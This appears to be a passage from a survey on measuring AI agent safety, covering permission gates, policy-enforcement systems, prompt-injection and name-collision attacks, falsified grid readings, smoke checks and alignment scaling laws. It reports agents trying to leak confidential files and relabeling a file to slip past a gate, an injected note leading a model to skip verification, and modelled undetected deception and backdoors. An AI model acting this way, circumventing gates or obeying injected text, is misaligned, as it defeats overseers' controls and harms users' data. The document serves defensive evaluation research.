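To learn about the model, researchers have to record what it tried to do. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) did this in an experiment on handing over confidential files. An agent holds a file that a specialist needs to work on. A specialist in its own organization can do the job, while one at another organization offers a better payoff but may not receive the file without approval. X tested several safeguards in 384 episodes each, divided among four language models. Without any rule, the agent improperly gave the file to the outsider in 46 episodes.

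| Safeguard | Episodes with an attempted violation | Episodes with an executed violation | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed written rule, no gate | 0 | 0 | 365 |
| Gate that checks the file's original permission | 51 | 0 | 367 |
| Gate that checks the file's current permission | 46 | 22 | 358 |

The first two rows both show zero executed violations, but the zeros are different kinds of evidence. The agents with the written rule could have sent the file away, so their zero is evidence about their behavior, and X's upper bound of about 0.99% applies to how often these agents send it in such scenarios. The gate that checked the original permission would have produced a zero with any agents, so the behavioral finding in that row is the 51 episodes in which the agent tried to send the file.

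The remaining gate's code was correct, but it checked the file's current permission instead of its original restriction. An agent could relabel the file, which changed the current permission to "allowed" while the original restriction stayed in force. X included this weakness on purpose, so its existence was not a finding, but it was not known in advance whether agents would use it. They did so in 22 of the 96 episodes where they could. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22, and two of the four models never did it.

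Blocked attempts are worth counting, even though they do no harm themselves, because an agent that keeps trying may find a route the gate does not cover. With this weaker gate, the agents went on to commit a violation in 8 of the 32 episodes in which the gate had blocked them at least once. Estimating attempts from runs without a gate is risky because blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next. Ray shows that data from ungated runs need not determine how the gated system will behave.

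Published rates differ in what they count. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe only if the agent executed a violating action, and excludes actions that were only proposed or were blocked. This is a sensible measure of harm, but if a gate enforced the same criteria, the rate would be zero by construction, and researchers would have to count attempts separately to learn anything about the agent.

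### NOMOS

A gate's effect on real violations can still be tested empirically if the people scoring violations use something other than the gate's own rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that turns a company's written policy into a gate. A language model extracts candidate rules from the document, and ordinary software repairs or discards those that cannot work. The gate then applies the remaining rules without using a model. It takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent cannot get a payment through by claiming that the customer approved it.

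Yu and colleagues tested the gate on the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. They used an open model, gemma-4-26B, as both agent and customer, and ran each of 114 tasks four times without the gate and four times with it (456 simulations per condition). They say that scoring the runs by the rules the gate enforces "would be circular", so they wrote 11 rules by hand and applied them to the changes the agent had made to orders and accounts.

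| Retail, 456 simulations per condition | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that violated the policy | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Simulations that completed the task | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Simulations that completed it without a violation | 41.0% | 47.8% |

On the retail tasks, the agent made almost as many changes as before, so inactivity does not explain the drop in violations. On the benchmark's airline tasks, violations fell from 234 to 3, but changes also fell from 353 to 116, since two thirds of the original changes had been violations. The agent kept proposing forbidden changes in both domains. The gate blocked 208 requests on retail and 226 on airline, most of them because the customer had not confirmed the change.

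Of the 40 remaining violations on retail, 21 involved two clauses that the gate had no rule for. One restricts where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item. The hand-written scoring rules had originally omitted both clauses too, which Yu and colleagues discovered by having another language model review 160 changes and checking its objections against the transcripts. Adding the clauses to the scoring rules more than doubled the violation rate with the gate, from 3.3% to 6.9%, while the rate without it rose from 27.7% to 30.8%. A gate can therefore look safer than it is if the separate rules used to score it have the same omissions.

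The gate's rules and the scoring rules can also contain the same mistake. When Yu and colleagues replayed the airline runs, all 228 refusals that the gate would have made were correct under the scoring rules. But both sets of rules prohibited customers with basic economy tickets from upgrading the cabin while keeping the same flights, which the policy allows. The retail result also depends on how the confirmation clause is read. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the violation rates are 13.6% and 5.3%, and the gain in tasks completed without a violation almost disappears.

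The gate did even better against prompt injection in the simulated bank of the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 122 of 288 attacks, and the gate stopped it every time, so the attack success rate was 0%. In 8 other cases, the injected instructions led the agent to pay someone the user had paid before. The gate allowed these payments because the policy permits payments to known recipients, and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks.

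The benchmark can also err in the other direction, by counting blocked attacks as successes. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent in AgentDojo's office-chat tasks, 10.5% of attacks counted as successful even though the gate had blocked every malicious action. AgentDojo scores that attack by the actions the agent requested, whether or not they took effect. The rate was zero in Yu and colleagues' separate count of executed attacks.

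### What a block costs

A gate that refuses everything would satisfy Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, so the count of executed violations needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness. They propose targets for both. Agents under attack should execute no forbidden actions, while the gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate requests and reduce task success by less than 10%. Only the usefulness targets measure something the theorem does not already guarantee, though missing the safety target would reveal a fault in the gate.

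The loss of completed tasks varies widely between kinds of work. In AgentDojo without any attacks, Yu and colleagues' gate reduced the share of completed travel tasks from 75.0% to 70.0%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few tasks. On the office-chat tasks, the share fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often require the agent to act on a name or link it finds in messages, and the gate blocks actions on targets that the user did not name. It cannot distinguish a colleague's name in a message from an attacker's. An otherwise similar set of rules left 57.1% of the office-chat tasks achievable, but some of its rules checked for a "recipient" field in tools that don't have one, so they never blocked anything. With this set of rules, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded.

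Reddy and colleagues checked the refusals of each of their airline gates against the benchmark's correct solutions. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Both gates are deterministic and enforce their rules exactly as written.

The outcome after a refusal depends on the agent. In X's experiment, agents blocked by the gate that checked the original permission later finished the job properly in 44 of 51 episodes. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, because a forbidden change would often have ruined the task anyway. But on one task the agent was blocked repeatedly, never found a permitted plan, and failed all five trials.

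### When the agent and the gate believe the same thing

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied what happens when false information reaches both the agent and the gate. In a simulated local power grid with many solar installations, the grid operator limits how much power the installations may export. A request to raise the limits is safe if every voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value. As in Rafy's system, the gate simulates the request first. The simulation starts from an estimate of the grid's current state, based partly on readings the installations send over the internet. An attacker who falsifies those readings deceives both the agent and the gate.

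Xia generated 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the safety limit, and hid the grid's true state from the gates. When the attacker falsified the readings, a gate with standard tests for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. It would have rejected 99% of the same requests if the readings had not been falsified. Xia then designed a gate that also uses readings from four electricity meters outside the attacker's control, and tries out part of the request before approving the whole. It approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests, but also rejected 22% of the safe ones. At first, attackers who knew how this gate worked got 87% of unsafe requests past it by exploiting a weakness in its simulation. After Xia fixed the weakness, they got 20% past it.

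Xia next had language models decide on requests, at first with no gate. Three Claude models faced 174 unsafe requests with falsified readings and caused no violations. This zero is also behavioral evidence, with an upper bound of 2.1% on the violation rate. The models had usually checked the independent meters unprompted, but this habit was fragile. When the attacker added a note saying that verification was not required, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests in full without reading a meter.

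In the last experiment, Xia offered the improved gate to the agents as a tool they could call. In the voluntary condition, the grid carried out whatever the agent submitted. In the mandatory condition, it carried out only limits that the checker had approved. Each agent had 298 episodes per condition, 164 of them with unsafe requests.

| Who decides | Episodes with the checker used, when voluntary | Violations, voluntary | Violations, mandatory |
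|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 | 14 |
| A script that never calls the checker | 0% | 72 | 0 |

Making the checker mandatory did not reduce the models' violations, and the small increases are well within chance. The models nearly always used the checker even when it was optional, and it had approved the action in every violation but one. In that exception, the checker's own trial step pushed a voltage 0.01% over the limit. Nearly all of the violations involved a mistake in the grid's records, which listed a solar installation on the wrong electrical phase. The simulation relied on that record, and so did the checker when it interpreted the meter readings.

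The approval requirement worked as intended on the script. It prevented all 72 of the script's violations, but only by blocking every action, since the script never asked for approval. In the mandatory condition, the number of actions executed without the checker's approval is zero by construction. Reporting only that number would have left out all 26 of the models' violations. Xia found them by scoring each action against the hidden true voltages.

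### The debate over guaranteed safety

Advocates of enforced boundaries draw on the history of computer security. For years attackers broke into databases by typing commands into fields meant for data, and filters that looked for suspicious text never fully stopped them. The remedy was to send commands and data through separate channels. Bhattarai and Vu think AI agents need the same kind of remedy. They argue that even a 5% success rate for attacks is too high if a single success leaks a password. They think training a model to behave well addresses a different problem, since even a well-behaved model cannot verify where text came from.

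*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims for quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems that act in the world at large. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes whether the system meets the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a research priority but notes that such world models "remain challenging to construct". One proposal it lists would extract what a trained system has learned and rewrite it as code that people can verify. It concedes that this will work for some abilities and not others, just as a physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognize their mother.

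Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification or the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a supporter of the program, names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial critiques. In the discussion below the reply, one commenter responds to the suggestion that the approach could handle AI systems able to exploit human psychology by asking how anyone would produce a sound mathematical model of human psychology to prove things about. The experiments above lend this objection some support. Rafy and Xia had to model only voltages and power lines, which engineers understand very well, and a wrong rating or a mislabeled phase still let unsafe actions through.

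In reply to critics, Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the specification may contain probabilities, so the program might guarantee a quantified limit on the risk of harm rather than a failure rate of zero. This answers the charge of overpromising, but a probability of harm also has to come from a model of the world, so the critics' question about the model remains. Another reader concedes that most of the program is in its infancy but defends the part about making software more secure. The specification there describes computers, which people designed, so it has a better chance of being right.

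The program's supporters also plan to monitor systems while they run. The further objection that this would be pointless if they really had a guarantee seems mistaken, because the guarantees in Rafy's paper and in Moon and Varshney's are conditional. Monitoring can reveal that a condition has stopped holding, for example that a line is carrying more current than the simulation predicted.

Some theorists argue that mathematics itself limits what can be verified. The main result of *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) is that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every policy-compliant case once the cases become complex enough. This rules out a universal verifier, but it is less of a problem for a developer who needs a proof about one system and can design that system to make the proof possible. Bhattarai and Vu respond similarly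 to the objection they consider most serious, that nobody can decide in general whether an action is safe. Their gate enforces a policy that people have written, and they accept that a cautious policy will sometimes block legitimate work.

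## Smoke checks and other evidence that the apparatus works

Even a gate backed by a proof has to be installed, connected to an agent and switched on, and any of these steps can go wrong. Engineers usually begin with a smoke check to see whether the system runs at all. The term probably comes from plumbing, where plumbers have blown smoke into pipes to find leaks since the 1870s. Electronics engineers borrowed it for switching on a new circuit board. If the board smokes, they turn off the power and skip the remaining tests.

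MDN's *Smoke test*, an entry in a glossary for web developers, lists typical questions for software, such as whether the program starts correctly and whether a tester can save a blank user account. If the program fails at this level, more detailed testing would waste time. A smoke check may include unit tests, which run individual functions on their own, but its purpose is to cover the whole system quickly and shallowly.

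A pilot is closer to a real study than a smoke check is. Medical researchers define it as a future study, or part of one, run on a smaller scale to find out whether and how to proceed (*Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*). *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!* argues that pilots are neither designed nor large enough to show whether a treatment works. Showing that requires a confirmatory run, whose size and analysis the researchers fix beforehand. People are still tempted to read a pilot as a small result because it can produce the same kind of data as the full study.

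### Verification and validation

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm proposed the question "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation, as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification tests compare a product with its written requirements, usually in a controlled environment, while validation tests check under realistic conditions whether it does what its users need.

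An engineer verifies the file assistant's gate by checking that it blocks deletions outside the permitted folder. Validation would mean checking whether people still have their files after using the assistant for a month. A smoke check is a quick, partial form of verification. But verification can also require behavioral evidence. If the specification requires that the model attempt a forbidden deletion in fewer than 1% of runs, somebody has to run the model and count how often it does.

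Three experiments in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) compare equations with simulations of the mathematical model from which the equations were derived. The paper describes these experiments as "falsification and implementation checking, not external validation". They can reveal mistakes in the algebra or the code, but they don't test how real agents behave. The paper labels its only experiment with a live language model a "pilot".

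### Bugs that would have looked like results

Everybody notices a crash. Smoke checks are more valuable against faults that leave a believable number behind.

Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested a memory aid for a small coding agent. When the agent's conversation grows too long, its software cuts the older part, and the agent's earlier findings disappear. The memory aid was supposed to restore them. Before the main runs, each version of the agent had to pass small checks on tasks outside the main set, and these checks exposed three faults:

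- The software mistook the memory tool's attempt to write a file for an attempt to escape its permitted folder, and rejected it.
- Some file paths pointed to the wrong place, which made the memory unavailable and would have mixed up notes from tasks running at the same time.
- The agents never looked anything up in the memory or wrote any notes, so the "memory" condition would have run with an empty memory.

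Renor writes that all three faults would have produced plausible but wrong results. For the third, Renor changed the design so that the software automatically put the agent's latest finding back into the conversation.

The agent solved 47 of 98 tasks with the memory aid and 48 without it. A memory aid that was never switched on could easily have given the same result, so this finding of no difference is informative only because of the earlier checks. Even with the repaired tool, the software had something to restore at only 47% to 65% of the cuts in the first 48 tasks.

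Renor also checked its tasks by running the known correct solution to each of the 129. Only 37 solutions passed. Most of the others failed because the test environment lacked packages or had the wrong versions. Repairs raised the number that passed to 105. Without them, the scoring would have counted tasks that no agent could pass as agent failures.

*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026) describes a much longer smoke phase. The main study gave sixteen sessions of one Claude model a database of 12,499 porous materials and up to a week to find the best one for storing methane. Two other agents first tested the apparatus for 65.5 hours. Kim had excluded them from the analysis in advance, so nobody could decide later whether to count their results.

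This phase revealed more than a dozen cases in which "a success signal referred to the wrong object". A simulation program could exit normally after a fatal error in its input. The script that set up each agent's workspace would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that it had verified the files. Files meant to show that a session was active could keep changing after the session had died, so Kim instead measured whether the session's transcript was growing. Kim also adopted a general rule to judge a step's success by the output it was supposed to produce, not by a message that it had finished.

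Coding agents need a similar rule for checking their own work. According to *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, requesting a check and seeing the test program run does not show that the test reached the relevant code. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tells agents to treat successful compilation, a running process or an open network port as supporting evidence, to use only when they cannot test the required behavior more directly. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, devotes a separate part of its guidance on automated evaluations to debugging.

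### Correct calculations on a faulty entry

Kim's main study also shows what checks of the apparatus can miss. Eight of the sixteen agents had to pass checks, one of which required them to rerun their final calculation from saved files. All eight reran it, compared with one of the eight agents that received the same advice without enforcement.

Yet fifteen of the sixteen agents, including seven with enforced checks, chose the same invalid database entry as the best material. The real material contains negatively charged ions between its layers. Somebody preparing the database had removed them along with the solvent, and the simulation treated the empty space as room for methane. One agent reproduced the resulting value almost exactly and passed every enforced check. At least ten agents noted something odd about the material but took it as an explanation for the high capacity.

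Kim had found the faulty entry before the study began and did not tell the agents. The calculation was right, and more repetitions would only have confirmed it. To catch the error, an agent had to check whether the entry described a complete material, for example by adding up its electric charges. Kim concludes that effective checks must test the object under study as well as the calculation.

### Injected faults and encountered hazards

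A safety test can run correctly without exposing the system to the hazard it is meant to test. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robot arms by introducing faults, such as moving an object or delaying an arm's commands. Their software recorded separately whether each fault took effect and whether the robot then met the intended hazard. For instance, a fault in the timing of a handover does not test the robot's response if the run ends before the robot hands anything over.

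To check the method, they injected 1,600 faults, 200 of each of eight types, and confirmed that every one had taken effect. The table shows four of the types and the total.

| Injected fault | Faults confirmed | Robot met the intended hazard | Robot violated a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed gripper command | 200 | 103 | 76 |
| Moved object | 200 | 116 | 68 |
| Delayed arm commands | 200 | 163 | 68 |
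| Changed handover timing | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All eight types | 1,600 | 1,230 (76.9%) | 699 (43.7%) |

The robots met the hazard in 1,230 of 1,600 tests and avoided a violation in 531 of those, or 43%. In the other 370 tests, the robot failed the task for some ordinary reason and never met the hazard. Counting every test without a confirmed fault as safe would raise the rate to 901 of 1,600, or 56%. But a clumsier robot would then look safer, because it would fail more often before reaching any danger.

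Completing the task doesn't show that a robot acted safely either. In a later experiment, Tian and colleagues found 82 valid tests in which the robot completed its task despite violating a safety requirement.

They also ran 1,600 controls in which the intervention changed nothing, and the software attributed no safety failures to a fault in any of them. Under the published outcome rule, a run can count as a safety failure only if the records confirm that the fault took effect. The zero therefore probably shows that the software followed this rule. That is useful evidence about the implementation, but it doesn't show that the safety checks raise no false alarms.

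### Scripted stand-ins for models

Software around a language model is easier to test if the model always does the same thing, so researchers sometimes replace the model with a script that gives fixed responses. Kumar (2026) did this in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, which studies A2A, a protocol through which AI agents find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes a card with a display name. Some programs use that name to decide where to send a task, so an attacker whose agent has been admitted to the system can try to divert tasks by giving it the same name as a trusted agent, such as "payments".

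Kumar tested seven such programs. Six sent the trusted agent's task to the attacker's agent, and the seventh put both agents on one shared route. This finding is about ordinary software, so it doesn't depend on a language model.

The attacker's reply might also persuade the receiving model to misuse a tool. In two of the programs, Kumar showed that the reply reached a model with access to a tool reserved for the host system. A script stood in for the model, and it called the tool. Kumar lists this result as "plumbing proven" and explains that the script's behavior does not measure how reliably the attack would work against a production model.

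The test could have failed, for example if the program had discarded the reply before the model saw it, so passing it is good evidence that the path exists. But the script would have called the tool no matter how often real models fall for the trick, so the result is no evidence about how often they do (the likelihood ratio is 1).

A stand-in is useful if it does not replace the part under test. The three-line Python test of the permission gate replaced the gate, which left nothing to test. Kumar instead replaced the model to test the software around it. Even with a suitable stand-in, someone eventually has to test the real parts together. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* likewise tells agents that a temporary stand-in can test isolated logic but cannot prove that the finished system works.

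### Testing an instrument on known answers

A safety test may find no problem because it is unable to detect one. Kaur's positive control guards against this by running the test on a model known to be dangerous. Researchers can also check their statistics beforehand on invented data with a known answer built in.

Suppose the authors of the file assistant paper want to know whether the gate changes how often the assistant attempts forbidden deletions. They could check their planned comparison as follows:

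1. Generate artificial results in which the assistant attempts a forbidden deletion in 6% of runs, both with the gate and without it. This is a *simulated null*, since there is no effect to find.
2. Repeat this thousands of times. A test with a stated false alarm rate of 5% should report a difference in about 5% of the repetitions.
3. Generate new results with a *planted effect*, such as a fall from 6% to 3% when the gate is on, and count how often the test detects it.

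A standard test would detect this planted effect about 60% of the time with 500 runs in each condition, but less than once in 5,000 repetitions with ten runs in each. Readers would therefore learn nothing about an effect of this size from a finding of "no significant difference" after ten runs.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) made such checks before running experiments on emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model trained further on a narrow kind of bad material, such as reckless medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that might explain this.

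Nadaf wanted each statistic to be able to vary, raise false alarms no more often than its stated rate, detect a planted effect, and increase with the size of that effect. A statistic without the last property may detect an effect but cannot measure its size.

Of the six simulations, three changed the design. One concerned a language model that judged how aligned each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge used only about ten different values, so the share of answers scoring below 30 depended heavily on how often it wrote one particular number. The simulation showed that this share was fragile, and Nadaf made the shift in the average score the main judged measure. (The abstract still gives the shares, but its main contrast, a fall from 27.7% to 0.0%, is too large for this to matter much.)

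Another simulation showed that ratios became very unstable when the denominator might be zero, so Nadaf stopped reporting such ratios. The remaining simulation showed that a planned comparison would have indicated an interaction between kinds of training data even where none existed.

These simulations use only invented data, so they contain no information about the language model and can only show that a method of analysis is unfit for use. To check an instrument under more realistic conditions, Nadaf also planted signals in the actual measurement procedure. One experiment tested whether the model's loss, a measure of its error, was unusually flat along the directions of interest. The instrument returns an exponent of 2 for an ordinary curve and a higher number for a flatter one. It gave 4.00 for a planted flat curve, 2.00 for a planted ordinary one, and 2.001 for the directions of interest.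 Because the instrument detected the planted flatness, its finding of no unusual flatness along the directions of interest is believable.

To see how much results vary by chance, Renor ran the real model without the memory aid twice on the same 48 tasks. Nine tasks had different outcomes in the two runs, and the second run solved three more than the first, a gain of 6.3 percentage points with an identical setup. The memory aid's apparent gain on those tasks was 8.3 points. On 50 new tasks, the agent did 10 points worse with the memory aid. Renor calculates that a comparison of 48 tasks could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more.

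Even when an instrument passes all these checks, the meaning of a result can remain unclear. Nadaf recomputed 24 headline quantities from the raw data and all of them matched, but points out that recomputing would reproduce any error in how the responses were labeled. The intervention that reduced misaligned answers to zero also removed the narrow behavior that the training had taught. Nadaf did not run the test that could show whether the model had lost its misalignment or its ability to portray any bad character.

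### Row (c) of the invented example

According to row (c), the file assistant's pipeline completed on all ten sample prompts. This makes it less likely that the zeros elsewhere in the table come from a program that never started. But it provides almost no evidence about the assistant's tendencies, because an assistant that tries to delete the user's photographs can complete the pipeline as easily as one that doesn't.

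The score of ten out of ten is also less impressive than it looks if the authors fixed whatever broke and reran the check until everything passed, as most programmers do. In that case, a perfect score was close to inevitable by the time they wrote the table.

The same ten runs could provide weak behavioral evidence if they used the real model, gave it an opportunity to attempt a forbidden deletion, and recorded what it tried to do. The authors would also have to report any earlier runs they discarded. If none of the ten logs contained an attempt, the 95% upper bound on the attempt rate would be 26%, assuming independent runs. This would be strong evidence against frequent attempts but very little evidence against occasional ones. An assistant that makes an attempt in half its runs would produce ten clean logs with a probability of only about 0.001, but one that does so in 6% of its runs would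 produce them with a probability of 0.54.

Renor's smoke checks provided evidence of this kind. The agent wrote no notes in six smoke runs. This suggested that it seldom used its memory, and Renor changed the design as a result, but six runs were too few to show whether the agent ever used it. In the main runs, it wrote notes in 6 of 48 (12.5%). At that rate, the probability of six runs without a note is about 0.45, compared with 0.016 if the agent wrote notes in half of its runs.

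This reading also depends on knowing that the tool worked. In the main runs on one of the computing services, the software flagged 11 of the 16 with memory as "plumbing failed", but Renor found that the machinery had worked in all 11. In four of them the agent never consulted the memory, and the other seven had nothing to restore when the conversation was cut.

Smoke runs can be much stronger evidence against a safety claim than for it. If one of the ten logs showed the assistant trying to delete the user's photographs, the claim that it never tries to would be false, however small the study.

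## Expected and simulated results

Some tables in AI safety papers contain numbers that nobody obtained by running the system. Instead, the authors wrote down what they expected to find or calculated what would follow from their assumptions. Researchers can hardly plan an experiment without such numbers, but 5% looks the same in a table whether somebody measured it, hoped for it or picked it as an example.

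### Seven kinds of unmeasured number

Suppose a table lists an attack success rate of 5%, and nobody has run the attack. The number could be any of the following.

| Kind | What the 5% means | What would justify it | Wording that marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The authors think they will measure about 5% | A reason to expect it, and a stated result that would count against it | "We predict" |
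| Design target | The system has to reach 5% to be good enough | An argument that 5% is acceptable | "Must not exceed" |
| Power calculation | The authors assume 5% to work out how many runs they need | A source for the assumption, and the formula | "To detect a fall from 10% to 5%" |
| Extrapolation | A trend measured in smaller models reaches 5% at this size | Measurements over a stated range, and a reason to think the trend continues | "Fitted on models up to 72B" |
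| Simulation output | A program calculated 5% from chosen inputs | Sources for the inputs, checks of the code, and results for other inputs | "Simulated, assuming that" |
| Illustration | The 5% makes an explanation easier to follow | Only that it is clear | "Illustrative" |
| Placeholder | The authors will replace the 5% later | Nothing, so it should not survive into a published paper | "To be measured" |

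A measurement of 12% would refute the hypothesis and the extrapolation. It would not refute the design target, because missing the target is a fault in the system and the target may still be right. It would also not affect the illustration, which never depended on the facts.

Some papers label such material well. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) marks a diagram of its theory "conceptual, not estimated". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) has a table that labels each of its main ideas with a status, such as "working hypothesis" or "testable analogy", and warns that one of them is "not an impossibility theorem". Two papers on controlling AI agents leave out missing results instead of using placeholders. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark and promises results in a future release, while *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production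 AI Agents* (2026) measures one component and invites others to test the whole system.

### Canale's toy model

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) studies whether AI models become harder to align as they grow. It contains both chosen and measured values of the same quantity, which makes it unusually good for comparing them.

For each type of risk r, Canale defines the alignment burden as the effort needed to bring a model of size N down to a fixed failure rate. The hypothesis is that this burden follows a power law:

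B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r)

The exponent α_r determines how quickly the burden grows. If the model becomes ten times larger, the burden grows about four times with an exponent of 0.6, ten times with an exponent of 1, and about fourteen times with an exponent of 1.15. Canale compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to the model. When the exponent is below 1, the burden takes a shrinking share of the budget, so "scaling helps". Near 1, the budget keeps pace with the burden, and above 1 the developer accumulates "alignment debt".

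Canale then builds a deliberately simplified "toy" model to work out what such laws would imply. It has four risks and a base exponent of 0.7, 1 or 1.5. Each risk's exponent is the base plus a fixed shift. The table shows the "balance" world, where the base is 1.

| Risk | Share of failures at the start | Chosen shift | Resulting exponent | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 40% | −0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
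| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 30% | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means) | 20% | +0.15 | 1.15 | Yes |
| Deception | 10% | +0.30 | 1.30 | Never, because nobody detects it |

Correcting a model uses some of its capacity, and growing the model adds capacity. Canale calls the unused share "headroom". It starts at 53.1%, and the model doubles in size every round. Relative to the model's size, the capacity needed to correct jailbreaks shrinks, the capacity needed for sycophancy stays the same, and the capacity needed for reward hacking grows by about 11% (a factor of 2^0.15) with each doubling, reaching eight times its initial value after 20 doublings. Headroom climbs to 61.1% as jailbreaks take up a smaller share, then declines, and by round 22 the corrections need more capacity than the model has.

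The world with a base exponent of exactly 1 ends in debt. Canale proves that this happens whenever the largest exponent among the corrected risks is above 1, whatever the average is. But the exponent is 1.15 only because Canale added 0.15 to 1 for reward hacking. Without that shift, Canale's formula gives a headroom that settles at about 74% instead of running out.

The toy model's other striking result also depends on a choice Canale made. "Observed alignment" is 100% by definition, because it counts only detected failures and the model corrects all of those. "True alignment" also counts undetected deception. With that included, the corrected share of the failures that appear at a given size falls from 90.0% at the start to 47.8% at a size of one million, because Canale gave the largest shift to deception, the one risk that goes undetected. With a shift of 0.15 for deception, the share would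 approach two thirds, and with a smaller shift it would approach 100%.

Canale points out both dependencies, and the toy model is still useful. For example, it shows how someone could be misled in good faith by fitting a single exponent to the detected failures of the smaller models in the balance world. They would get 0.913 and conclude that alignment keeps pace, although the burden eventually grows with exponent 1.15. Canale proves more generally that if a total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates the growth at larger sizes. This result is a good reason to distrust some extrapolations, and it doesn't depend on any of the chosen shifts.

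### Canale's measured exponents

Canale estimated a real exponent by reanalyzing published data from Howe and colleagues, who had turned eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, into text classifiers and trained them to resist attacks. Canale counted the computation used in this training until at most 10% of attacks succeeded, a result the next check had to confirm. For the main task, spotting spam, this computation grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of the computation originally used to train the model, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

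The toy model's balance world also has an exponent of 0.60 for jailbreaks. Canale got that value by subtracting 0.40 from 1. The match doesn't count as confirmation, because the toy model's other two worlds have jailbreak exponents of 0.30 and 1.10, and one of the three was fairly likely to be close to whatever Canale measured. The measured exponent, however, could have been above 1.

The exponent was measured rather than chosen, so flaws in the experiment can affect it. The smallest model was trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, which probably inflated the cost for small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models were all trained for the same number of rounds, but they alone give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive. None of the classifiers trained against a weaker attack reached the target, so there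 was no exponent to report for them.

Canale then ran a pilot on Qwen2.5, another open model family, with sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. The table gives the intervals Canale used to classify each risk. They are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several analyses at once. Canale decided in advance to conclude that scaling helps if the whole interval is below 0.9.

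| What the training had to correct | Exponent | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on Pythia spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers, Qwen2.5 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power, Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
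| Planted backdoor with an unknown trigger, Qwen2.5 | Could not be estimated | None | Undetermined |

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only after a certain trigger. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the behavior at every size, but when the examples didn't include it, the behavior remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

The toy model could never have returned "undetermined" because its exponents are exact. A reader who looks only at the central values can easily miss the difference between an exact exponent and an estimated one. In an exploratory calculation, Canale estimated how fast the effort needed to correct false answers was growing at the largest Qwen2.5 model. The estimate was 1.15, the same as the toy model's exponent for reward hacking, but its interval ran from 0.04 to 2.34. The data for the largest models are therefore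 compatible both with scaling helping a great deal and with serious debt.

The favorable result for false answers also weakened under a different target. Larger models gave fewer false answers before any correction, so they started closer to the original target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own initial rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 (both read the same way), and the verdict became undetermined.

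The paper also includes unmeasured numbers outside the toy model. For example, Canale calculates that estimating an exponent to within 0.1 from five to eight model sizes requires the scatter between sizes to be no more than 0.11 to 0.19 (as a standard deviation of the logarithm of the burden). The scatter in the Pythia data was 0.59. The formula was correct, but a study planned around the smaller figures would have produced a less precise estimate than intended.

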